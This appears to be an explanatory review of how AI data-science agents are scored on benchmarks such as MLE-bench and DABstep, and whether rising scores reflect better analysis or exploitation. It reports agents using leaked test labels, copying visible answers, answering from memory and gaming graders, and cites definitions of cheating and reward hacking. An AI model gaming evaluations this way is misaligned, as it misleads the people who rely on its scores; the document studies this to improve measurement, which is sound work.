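# Do benchmark gains for AI data-science agents reflect better analysis or exploitation of the evaluation?

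## What do AI data-science agents do, and how are they scored?

An AI data-science agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read data files, write and run code, look at the output and submit a result. The result may be an answer to a question, such as which card scheme had the most fraud, or a file of predictions, such as how likely each comment is to break the rules. Companies and universities build these agents to do work that data analysts and machine learning engineers do by hand, and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Scores have risen fast since 2024, but it is harder to tell whether the agents' analysis has improved at the same pace. That depends on what an agent does during a task and what earns it a point.

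### One agent, one question

Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025), in *DABstep*, built a benchmark out of the daily work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. One of its questions reads: "Which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023?" Along with the question the agent gets a note on the format of the answer and a folder of files, among them a table of more than 100,000 anonymised payments and a written manual on how the business works. A run might go like this:

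1. The model receives the question and the list of files. It replies with a few lines of Python that print the column names and first rows of the payments table.
2. The software around the model runs that code and adds the output to the conversation. There is a column for the card scheme, one for the amount, and one that marks fraudulent payments.
3. The model writes code to work out a fraud rate per scheme. It has misspelt a column name, so the code crashes. The error message goes back to the model, which corrects the name and gets a rate for each scheme.
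4. "Fraud rate" could mean a share of payments or a share of money. The model searches the manual for a definition and redoes the calculation to match.
5. It submits one name, and a program compares that name with the answer key.

This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing is called ReAct, and most data-science agents use some version of it. Egg and colleagues count at least three rounds of running code for an easy fraud question like this one, and six or more for a hard question about the fees that card networks charge. Most of the analysis happens in step 4. But there are only a few card schemes, so a model that skipped the manual could well name the right one anyway and get the same mark.

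### Model, scaffold and grading harness

The run above involves three separate pieces of software. One is the language model, which only turns text into text, so it can't open a file.

The scaffold is the software that turns the model into an agent. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory of earlier steps, and any search over several candidate solutions. Some scaffolds are little more than a loop around a Python interpreter. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate one, in which one call to the model writes a script that summarises each data file, another proposes the next step of a plan, and another turns the plan into code. A further call has the model judge, without access to the correct answer, whether the result is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the scaffold either adds a step or cuts the plan back to the last step that looked sound,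 then repeats the process.

The grading harness sets up the task, starts the agent and scores its submission. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model and scaffold together, under a particular harness's rules, and the same model can score very differently in different scaffolds.

### Tests with an answer key

One kind of benchmark supplies files, asks questions about them and checks the answers against a key. Five of these come up often:

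- DAEval, from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *InfiAgent-DABench*, has 257 public questions on 52 tables that they collected from GitHub.
- QRData asks for statistical and causal reasoning about data sheets, many of them from textbooks.
- DiscoveryBench asks for a hypothesis that the data support, and a language model marks it against a reference hypothesis.
- DABstep has 450 questions on payments data and the manuals that go with them.
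- KramaBench has 104 tasks in six domains, by the count in *Fail Loudly* (2026), and the agent has to find the right files first: *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) puts the astronomy part alone at about 1,500 tables.

Benchmarks get their questions and answer keys in different ways. For DAEval, GPT-4 wrote the questions, with strict instructions on method and format so that each would have a single answer. OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis, itself an early data-science agent, then answered every question three times. Hu and colleagues kept an answer only if all three attempts agreed, and human experts removed about 15% of what was left. DABstep's questions come from real internal queries at Adyen. Most of its answers are secret, so developers submit their agents' answers to an online leaderboard, which scores them.

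The number of questions can overstate how many different analyses the benchmark tests. Egg and colleagues wrote 95 core questions and made variants of some by changing the month, the merchant or a threshold, partly to make lucky guesses and memorised answers count for less. The 378 hard questions come from 23 core ones, so an agent that gets one hard analysis right can answer about sixteen questions correctly. In early 2025, the best model Egg and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly answered 76% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones. Nam and colleagues reported that DS-STAR scored 45% on the hard questions.

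### Tests on held-out data

In the other kind of benchmark, the agent is given data without the answers and scored on how well it predicts them. This relies on a long-standing safeguard in machine learning, which is to split data into training, validation and test sets.

Take 1,000 past loans, some repaid and some not. An analyst fits models to 800 of them (the training set), uses another 100 to choose between the models (the validation set) and puts the last 100 away for the final score (the test set). Why not report the validation score and save the trouble? Suppose the analyst tries twenty models, all equally good, each of which would be right about 80% of loans in the long run. On a sample of 100 loans, chance alone moves a model's accuracy by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the twenty models make their mistakes independently, the best of them will show an accuracy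 of around 87% on the validation set. The analyst picks it, runs it on the test set, and can expect 80%. The other seven points were luck. (Models fitted to the same rows share many of their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller than this.)

The validation score in this example is a public score, which the analyst or agent can see and optimise. The test score is a hidden score, and it stays informative only as long as nobody uses it to choose between candidates. The distinction matters more for agents than for people because an agent can try hundreds of candidates in a day.

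Choosing how to split off a validation set is part of the analysis. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a contest to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given forum rule. The test set contains rules that never occur among the 2,029 labelled comments. A random split would put the same rules in the training and validation sets, making the model look better than it is. The agent instead did much the same as a careful human analyst would have. Its code held out one rule at a time, fitted a model on the others and checked how well it ranked comments under the missing rule. Then it refitted the model on all the labelled comments and wrote its predictions for the test comments to a file.

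### MLE-bench

The best-known benchmark of this second kind is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which researchers at OpenAI built from contests on Kaggle. Kaggle is a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, often with prize money, and thousands of people compete for the best score. Competitors see their rank on a public leaderboard during the contest, but the final ranking comes from a private leaderboard computed on different data.

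Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those that ordinary users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, with tasks ranging from telling cats and dogs apart to finding ink in carbonised ancient scrolls. They rated each competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. They rated 22 as low (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

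Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. For those contests, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, which includes answers, usually by setting aside 10% of the rows. Some of these test sets are tiny. A contest on kidney images had eight labelled samples, and three of them became the test set. Chan and colleagues also rewrote each contest's scoring rule as a program that runs locally, so agents never interact with Kaggle.

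During a run, the agent has the contest description, the data, a computer with one graphics card and, in the standard setup, 24 hours. It can check the format of its submission file as often as it likes, but the checker gives no score, so its only feedback on quality comes from validation it sets up itself. The rules forbid the agent from entering predictions from its own knowledge or looking up other people's solutions.

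When the run ends, the harness scores the file and looks up where that score would have placed on the contest's private leaderboard. Medals follow Kaggle's thresholds:

| Teams in the contest | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 10% | top 20% | top 40% |
| 100–249 | top 10 teams | top 20% | top 40% |
| 250–999 | top 10 teams plus 0.2% | top 50 teams | top 100 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10 teams plus 0.2% | top 5% | top 10% |

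With 2,000 teams, the first 14 places earn gold and the first 200 earn a medal. The headline figure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least bronze.

This is a demanding standard, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests when Chan and colleagues checked. It is also slightly odd, because the human teams earned their places on different test rows, often years earlier and with older tools. Chan and colleagues list both differences as limitations, though they expect the scores to be comparable on average. A medal is also all or nothing, so a tiny change in score can decide it when the scores are close. The *mle bench* repository, which holds OpenAI's code and the official leaderboard, lists three contests in which the best and median human scores barely differ. Ranking agents by medals can also give a different order from ranking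 them by average placement. *MLE-World* (2026) compared two agents, and the one that won gold twice as often (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%) placed about ten percentile points lower on average.

### From 17% to over 60%

In October 2024 the best combination that Chan and colleagues tried was OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, made for Kaggle contests. AIDE drafts a solution, debugs it, tries to improve it and branches out from whatever works, through as many as 500 candidates. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. The official leaderboard gives 17.1% for the same pair, and a selection of its later entries shows how fast the figure moved:

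| Entry | Scaffold | Language model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Sep 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| Nov 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 61.3% |

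Jin and colleagues summarize this as a rise from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. Between the table's first and last rows, the medal rate rose at every level of contest complexity, from 36% to 80% on low, from 8% to 58% on medium and from 12% to 42% on high. The table leaves out two entries from February 2026, at 62.7% and 77.8%, whose makers declared that their agents used leaked test labels.

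Scores have kept rising since. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own general-purpose scaffold and got 72.4%, averaged over three runs. When Opus 5 took turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on a shared folder of work, the pair reached 78.2%. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used two of Google's Gemini models and report 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, from one run each. They call 76.0% the highest score on the full benchmark, but Li and colleagues had published their 78.2% a month earlier. Even these results may not show what the best models can do, because Li and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra only on a separate programming problem.

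Li and colleagues gave each agent six hours and one Nvidia A10, the same type of graphics card that Chan and colleagues used in 2024, so the jump from 17% to 72% can't come from longer runs or a more powerful card. The first two rows of the table have the same model and time limit and differ by five points. In later rows, the model and the scaffold change together, so the table can't separate their effects. The newer models were also trained on more recent text, which may include more discussion of these contests, and some scaffolds search the web or draw on collections of past solutions. The harness scores only a file of predictions. If a model that the agent designed after studying the data produces the same file as a recipe that it remembered from a winner's write-up, the medal rate doesn't distinguish between them.

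## When is a higher score better analysis, and when is it exploitation?

Suppose one agent wins medals in 40% of contests and its successor in 60%. If the successor is a better analyst, it should keep most of its lead on contests that nobody has written about, but if it is only better at finding existing answers, its lead should shrink when it can't reach them. Experiments can therefore distinguish these explanations, but first someone has to decide what counts as analysis and what counts as a way around it.

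### What should the score measure?

An analyst has to work out what the question means, choose a method that can answer it and check the work. Jin and colleagues add practical machine-learning skills, such as diagnosing failures and producing a valid submission file. The model also has to fit the available memory and time, and its results have to hold on new data. The agent in the Reddit contest held out one rule at a time to test whether its results would hold.

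Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53% of the articles introducing them gave any evidence of construct validity.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) also named the problem that matters most here, "construct-irrelevant easiness", in which stray clues or familiar material let some people score well without the ability being tested. For example, a musician may do well on a sight-reading exam because they have already practised the piece. Conversely, an overly strict answer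 format can make an agent's score too low for reasons that have little to do with its analysis.

Messick warned that people will disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Skill at explaining mathematics might distort a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of some broader mathematical ability. Data analysis is similarly broad, and good analysts regularly use knowledge from outside statistics, such as what card fraud usually looks like.

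### Reported score, clean score and inflation

One way to make the question measurable is to name a shortcut, remove it and run the same agent again. The result is the agent's clean score, and the difference is inflation:

reported score = clean score + inflation

For two agents, it follows that:

gain in reported score = gain in clean score + change in inflation

Here is an example with invented numbers:

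| | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Clean score | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| Inflation | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Half of this gain comes from better analysis. If both agents' scores had been inflated by 15 points, the whole gain would have been real. So finding a shortcut in a benchmark doesn't by itself show that progress on it is fake; we also need to know how much each agent gained from the shortcut. Exposure to similar data in training raises the same issue. Hardt (2026) warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that differences in exposure skew comparisons between models and can make their ranking invalid.

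Score inflation can also hide part of an agent's improvement. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with four possible answers each, and agents guess at random whenever their analysis fails. An agent that can work out 20 answers will guess about 20 of the other 80 correctly and score about 40. A better agent that can work out 60 will guess about 10 of the other 40 correctly and score about 70. The score rises by only about 30 points, even though the better agent works out 40 more answers, because it guesses on fewer questions.

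A score can be called clean only with respect to a particular shortcut, and shortcuts can overlap. Suppose an agent gets 60 questions right, including 10 that it can't work out but can either guess or look up in a leaked file. If someone removes the file, the agent guesses those 10, and if someone instead rewrites the questions so that guessing fails, it looks them up. It scores 60 either way. The score falls to 50 only when both shortcuts are blocked, so two experiments that each block one can both find no inflation and miss the same 10 points.

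Removing a shortcut often means changing the tasks, which may make them easier or harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for this by comparing the model with other models. It finds where the model ranks among them on a similar reference test, then looks up what score that rank would earn on the original benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model gets 72% on the benchmark and 60% on the reference test. The benchmark is harder, so a model with 60% on the reference test should get only 37% on the benchmark. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, rather than the 12 points between the model's two scores.

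The reference test can be the same questions reworded, new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues regard a failure on reworded questions as the worst sign, because it suggests that the model memorised the exact wording. However, their method measures inflation relative to other models, so it can't detect inflation that all of them share.

### Hard cases

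Sometimes it isn't obvious whether something is a shortcut. A useful test is whether the gain would carry over to a new task with no published solution and data that nobody has analysed.

A correct guess from general knowledge mostly fails this test. An agent that names the right card scheme without opening the payments table would be right about another company only if that company were typical, and companies often want to find out whether they are. Using general knowledge within an analysis is different. If an agent calculates a fraud rate of 60%, finds it implausible and looks for the bug, the same habit will help it on the next dataset. Bean and colleagues recommend testing background knowledge separately when a benchmark requires it but isn't supposed to measure it. They want to avoid penalising models that lack this knowledge, but a separate test can also expose models that answer from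 it alone.

A gain from reading the winning write-up of the same competition doesn't carry over to a new task, because a new task has no such write-up. This is true whether the agent found the write-up on the web or the model learned it in training, although MLE-bench's rules forbid only looking it up. Jin and colleagues count using the write-up as data leakage, which they define to include any information about the task that wouldn't be available if the task were new. Not all of the score is inflation, because the agent still has to turn the write-up into working code and might have found a decent solution without it.

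A write-up from a similar competition is a legitimate source, since people also start on a new problem by reading how others solved similar ones. The gain should carry over to any task that resembles earlier ones. The exception is a write-up from a later competition in the same series, because its winners may have reused the winning code from the competition the agent is trying to solve. Jin and colleagues therefore allow only sources that the target competition can't have influenced.

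Honest tuning can go either way. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, built a system that launches agents in generations and lets later agents inherit the files of successful earlier ones. It picks the winners by a development score, which is the average result on five random splits of the training data. Tan and colleagues sent nothing to Kaggle until the search was over. They then took four full-length runs, the two that had placed highest and the two that had placed lowest, and submitted every generation that led to the final solution:

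| Contest | Improvement in development score | Share of leaderboard beaten, first to last generation | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S3E24 | 1.0% | 70.8% to 99.1% | no time order or duplicate rows |
| Bike Sharing Demand | 8.4% | 83.2% to 93.3% | from within the training period |
| TPS Feb 2022 | 0.3% | 37.7% to 39.4% | half of randomly held-out training rows have exact copies among the rest |
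| TPS Jul 2021 | 10.0% | 31.5% to 26.0% | from after the training period |

The contest with the largest improvement in development score was also the only one where the leaderboard score fell. One agent merged two earlier solutions and cut the development error from 0.123 to 0.117, but the error on Kaggle's hidden data rose from 0.248 to 0.344. Tan and colleagues had fixed random splits for development, and the agents followed their instructions. The paper doesn't claim to have proved why the hidden error rose, but a likely reason is that random rows from a period are easier to predict than the months that follow it. An improvement like this wouldn't carry over to new data, so publishing the development score would inflate the result. Tan and colleagues instead report Kaggle's score, which fell as it should.

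Gains from running more attempts carry over to new tasks if the user can afford the same number and has a sound way to pick the best one. Tan and colleagues gave a single agent a budget of 180 attempts per contest, and it beat an average of 61% of the leaderboard across 16 contests. The full system, with the same language model, beat 71%, though with so few contests the difference could be chance. Most of the single-agent runs stopped early, and the full system ran 4.7 times as many experiments at about 21 times the language-model cost. If the gain is real, a user with the same budget can get it on a new task too, but it doesn't mean the model has become better at analyzing data.

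The gain from multiple attempts disappears if the user has no way to pick the best one. If an agent answers a question correctly 30% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), which is the score on a benchmark that gives credit for any correct attempt. A user who can't tell which of the five answers is correct still has only a 30% chance of choosing a correct one.

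### Two ways to read a score

How to classify several of these cases depends on what the reader wants the score to measure. Tan and colleagues used public contests, some of them older than the models' training data. They therefore ask readers to take their results as "system performance under the benchmark's stated protocol", including whatever the model learned in training, and not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. On this reading, a remembered solution is part of the system, much as experience is part of a human analyst.

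There is a good case for counting a model's prior knowledge in its score. Nobody can remove that knowledge from a trained model, and customers get the whole system anyway. Two scaffolds that use the same model also have the same past exposure, although Tan and colleagues acknowledge that one scaffold may draw on it more than the other and that they haven't measured this.

On the new-task reading, a score should show how a system would handle a task it hasn't seen. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the main argument for this reading in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before data-science agents existed. He wrote that with enough prior knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task, and that this hides how well the system generalises. He accepted performance on a task as the right measure if, and only if, that exact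 task is the goal. He also observed that winning Kaggle models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. If so, even a score achieved without leaked solutions may be weak evidence of useful analysis.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score by itself measures performance on one dataset and one problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. Even the claim that a model would do as well on more rows of the same kind assumes that the test rows are independent of the model, come from the same distribution as the new rows and are numerous enough. A leaked test label breaks the independence assumption, so some gains are exploitation even under the protocol reading. To support a wider claim, the paper recommends stating it precisely, listing the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against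 each condition, and narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports.

The 61% medal rate from February 2026 means that the system would have won medals in about 61% of these contests, assuming little more than a fair run and comparable test sets. Concluding that the system does machine learning engineering at the level of a Kaggle medallist also requires that the 75 contests are representative of that work and that the system had no help it would lack elsewhere.

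The protocol reading suits an engineer comparing two scaffolds around one model, or a company whose routine jobs closely resemble the benchmark. Anyone who wants to know how an agent will do on unpublished data, or who cites medal rates as evidence of skill, needs the new-task reading. Chan and colleagues themselves describe MLE-bench as a test of "real-world ML engineering skills". The claim that agents have become better analysts also needs the new-task reading, so the gains behind it must persist without help that a new task wouldn't offer.

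### Why a score can mislead without any intent to cheat

An agent can exploit an evaluation without knowing that it is cheating. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody can tell them apart by the mark, and the second student's mark would be just as misleading if they had mistaken the key for a practice sheet.

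*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman), written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says a model cheats when it solves a task through a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators built it. NIST explains that such a solution makes the measurement invalid because it breaches the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines reward hacking as getting a high score with a solution that doesn't serve the real aim, whether through ordinary optimisation or deliberate exploitation.

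How the agent got its score matters for repairing a benchmark. Hamin and Edelman separate solution contamination, where the model obtains information that reveals the solution, from grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two because they need different remedies. Isolating the agent and reading its transcripts help against contamination, while grader gaming calls for a better grader.

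Intent still matters when deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue with its own consequences in real use. It also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the intended task can score lower than one that doesn't.

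## How many benchmark questions can be answered without the data?

The simplest shortcut to test for is answering without the data. The test is to hide the files, ask the same questions and measure how much of the score remains. *DSGym* (Nie et al., 2026) ran this test with five frontier language models on three of the benchmarks described earlier. The agents could still write and run Python, but they had no data files or web search.

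| Benchmark | Average drop without the files | Share of the score left |
|---|---|---|
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| DAEval | 86.8% | 13.2% |

If every question really needed its data, the last column would be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. With the files, strong models score about 60% on a cleaned-up version of QRData and about 90% on a cleaned-up DAEval. At those levels, the drops would leave about 36% on QRData and 12% on DAEval. (This takes the drops as proportions of the score. If they are percentage points, about 20% and 3% would be left.)

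Answer format probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks. DAEval often requires exact numbers that are hard to guess, such as a p-value to four decimal places. Guessing is easier on QRData, which has many multiple-choice questions, and on DiscoveryBench, which gives partial credit for a roughly correct hypothesis.

### Knowledge, memory and wording

One QRData question asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical. Without the data file, the agent ran no code and correctly answered "categorical", reasoning that a column with that name usually records whether someone smokes. Most statistics students would have given the same answer from ordinary knowledge of the field.

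Another question asks which group in an acupuncture trial had more patients free of pain after 24 hours. The agent looked for data files, found none, and recognised the trial as a textbook example. It then typed in results from its training, 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. From these it sensibly calculated rates of 23% and 4%. Someone who had never seen the textbook could also have answered correctly by assuming that the treatment worked.

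Together AI's announcement blog post, *DSGym* (2026), attributes the answers given without the data to information memorised in training. That explanation fits the acupuncture question but not the smoking one, and the drop in accuracy can't show how often models answer from memory rather than in some other way.

*Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that language models had memorised many popular tables. Without a check for this, its experiments would have suggested that GPT-4 often beats traditional statistical learning methods when given a few examples. Some models can also reproduce published causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that these models drew several well-known graphs almost perfectly without being shown any part of them, though they did worse on larger graphs. A model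 may therefore be able to answer a question about cause and effect in a well-known dataset without using the data.

A third way to answer a question without the data is to infer the answer from the question's wording. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) derives each question from a reference hypothesis, which consists of a context, some variables and a relationship between them. The question leaves out one of these parts and gives the rest. One question asks how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men. The reference answer is that the effect is larger for women (0.4995 against 0.4467). The question already contains the variables and both groups, so a model that guesses the direction has most of the answer.

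*GenoMAS* (2025) tested a baseline that does no analysis on 20 DiscoveryBench tasks. The baseline scored about 70 out of 100 on 9 of the tasks by echoing the question, and about 1.5 on the other 11. *GenoMAS* sorted the tasks by whether the baseline could solve them, so a large gap is expected, but it could solve nearly half. A score of 70 is also close to the practical maximum, because the language model used for grading gives the reference hypothesis only 85 when comparing it with itself.

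### A filter for shortcut questions

Nie and colleagues used the same test to clean up the benchmarks:

1. They read every question and removed those that nobody could score fairly, for instance because the wording was ambiguous or part of the answer was missing.
2. They gave the remaining questions to five frontier models without the data files.
3. If at least three of the five answered correctly, they removed the question. If two or fewer did, it stayed.

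The resulting collection has 972 data-analysis questions: 450 from DABstep, 90 from a new biology set, and 432 from DAEval and QRData combined. The published accuracies are consistent with 181 of those 432 coming from DAEval and 251 from QRData. For example, a score of 92.82% on DAEval is 168 out of 181. DAEval started with 257 public questions and QRData with 411, so on this split the two stages together removed about 30% of DAEval's questions and 39% of QRData's.

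The filter can account for at most about 57 of the 76 questions DAEval lost. It removes a question only if at least three of five answers given without the files are correct. The models averaged at most about 13% without the files, so the filter could have removed at most 22% of the questions. The other 19 or more must have been faulty.

On QRData, every model scored lower after the filter, by up to about 21% of its previous score, and small open-weight models dropped the most. Even the largest drop is much smaller than the 59.5% of the score that remained without the files. The 21% may still overstate the inflation, because questions like the one about smoking are also easy for an agent that opens the file, so removing them also makes the test harder.

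The filter also keeps some questions that have a shortcut and removes some that don't. If five models guess independently on a question with three options, at least three will be right 21% of the time, and the question will be removed even if it has no shortcut. With two options, this happens 50% of the time. The two-option questions that remain after all five models guessed are the ones most of them got wrong. If those models fall back on the same guesses when their analysis fails, they will get only 31% of these questions right, instead of the 50% expected by chance. A new model that wasn't used in the filter would still be expected to guess 50% right, and could look better for that reason alone.

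The filter also keeps questions that two of the five models can answer from memory, which gives those two an advantage. A question that was clean in January 2026 may not be clean now, because a model trained later may have seen a textbook or solution that the original five had not. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) avoids relying on a fixed panel by testing each model separately. Its benchmark asks models to find formulas in scientific data, and its memory check asks them to recall the best published formula without the data. The check covers all 1,652 combinations of 118 tasks and 14 models. This takes more testing than filtering the questions once, but it accounts for cases where one model can recall an answer that another has to work out from the data.

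### What does an agent do when it has the files?

An agent that can answer a question without the data may still use the data when it has them. For example, it may know that "smoke" is probably categorical and still open the file to check. The drop in accuracy when the files are hidden is therefore only a minimum estimate of how many correct answers depended on them. If a model loses 40% of its score, at least 40% of its correct answers depended on the files. The other 60% could have come from memory, analysis or both.

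Models can also get some answers right by guessing. Random guessing would score 33% on QRData if every question had three options, but some questions have numerical answers, so the real guessing rate must be lower and some of the 36% calculated above probably reflects knowledge. The percentages in the first table can't be compared directly without a guessing rate for each benchmark.

To find out where an answer comes from, researchers have to change the data and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark about which genes are active in individual cells. They chose questions that a simple statistic can decide, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a given gene. For each question, they made three altered versions of the data: one with the evidence removed,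 one with the evidence reversed so that it pointed to a different option, and one with only harmless changes, such as reordered cells. The harmless changes altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

Three Claude models, each run three times, averaged 95% with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was missing, the agents said the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of runs, and in most of those they still gave the original answer. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1, a marker for the cells that line blood vessels, from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When the evidence was reversed, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

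Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence. On this measure, the 95% falls to 41%. The standard is strict because it fails agents that do some analysis, using the remaining data to rule out the other options, but give the same answer as before without saying that evidence is missing. About a fifth of the correct answers fit this pattern, and a similar share look like pure recall. Another possible objection is that a good biologist should distrust data that contradict everything known about a gene. Zhang and Li reply that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%).

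Their most informative experiment replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The data held the same evidence as before, but the models could no longer use what they knew about the genes:

| Ten gene questions | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Follow reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Correct and responsive to both changes | 39% | 69% |

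Accuracy with the original data barely changed when the shortcut was removed, so the agents had been able to do the analysis all along. By the definition used earlier, inflation on these questions was close to zero, even though the models could answer 87% of them with no data. A high no-data score is a reason to suspect inflation, but it doesn't show how much there is.

The result is less reassuring for someone with unusual data. When the names were familiar, agents that could read the evidence correctly often went with what they already believed instead. Coded names also remove other helpful context, so prior beliefs may not be the whole explanation.

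### Other benchmarks

The share of questions that models can answer without data varies a lot:

- *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. Without tools for running code, and with a guess required for every task, models got under 9% right. The benchmark hides the results in the papers it hands out. When it left them visible, some agents scored 15–20% higher or more by copying the values.
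- *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) removed the tables from 500 multiple-choice questions. The tables came from Wikipedia, which language models read in training, yet every model did little better than chance.
- *Earth-Agent* (2025) asks about satellite and other Earth-observation data. Models with no tools, only the question and the name of a folder, got about 37% right.

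*Earth-Agent* treats the 37% as evidence that its benchmark is fair, because models can't answer everything from what they already know. That is a weak standard, since models still get more than a third of the answers right without seeing the data. Unless most of those answers are lucky guesses, the benchmark has the same problem as QRData.

A question can be hard to answer without the files even when its data are public. The Wikipedia questions were hard because the wrong options were difficult to tell from the right one without the table, and the astrophysics tasks were hard because their answers are specific results that few models have memorized. A question about a famous trial with only two possible answers is easier, because a model may have memorized the result or may guess correctly.

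### Levels and gains

The experiment by Nie and colleagues shows that scores on QRData and DiscoveryBench are weak evidence of analysis at any one time. But they averaged the results of five models of about the same age, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models get more points than older ones by answering without the data. Benchmark gains would be inflated if newer models did.

Older results don't fill the gap. In 2024, *DiscoveryBench* tested how well models could guess the answer from the question and a description of the dataset. GPT-4 scored 4.7 this way and 16.3 as a simple agent with the data, while Llama-3 scored 11.5 and 12.1. GPT-4o scored zero without the data because it declined to guess. A later model could raise its no-data score just by being more willing to answer, so a higher score would be weak evidence of memorisation.

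Zhang and Li tested models of different strength on the same questions, which comes closer to a comparison over time:

| Model | With data | Without data | Follows reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% |

Opus scores 11 points higher than Haiku, the smallest of the three models, both with and without the data. Based on these two columns alone, Opus might simply know more biology. It also follows reversed evidence less often than Haiku, though with 18 questions the differences between models are uncertain.

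But Zhang and Li also gave the three models four synthetic genetics problems, where knowledge of the field is little help and the answers are numbers that must fall within a set tolerance. Opus solved 42% of its attempts, Sonnet 17% and Haiku none. Four problems is a small sample, but the ranking suggests that Opus is also better at analysis. The 18 biology questions couldn't reveal this difference because Haiku could answer three-quarters of them without looking at the data.

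## How often are the answer keys and graders wrong?

Hiding the files can't reveal a faulty answer key. When the key is wrong, an agent loses the point for analysing the data properly and gains it by making the same mistake as the key's author. The grader, the program that compares answers with the key, can also make errors. It may reject "0.15" because the key has "15%" if it is too strict, or accept a partly wrong answer if it is too loose.

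Suppose a hospital table has one row per visit, and a question asks how many patients had some diagnosis. The author of the key counted rows, so anyone who came twice counts twice. Now suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 keys contain mistakes like this one, and two agents take the test:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 sound questions | 64 | 56 |
| Right on the 20 faulty questions | 16 | 3 |
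| Repeats the key's mistake on the faulty questions | 0 | 12 |
| Score with the original key | 64 | 68 |
| Score with the corrected key | 80 | 59 |

B leads by 4 points until someone corrects the key, and then trails by 21. In general, if a share f of the keys is wrong,

reported score = (1 − f) × p + f × m

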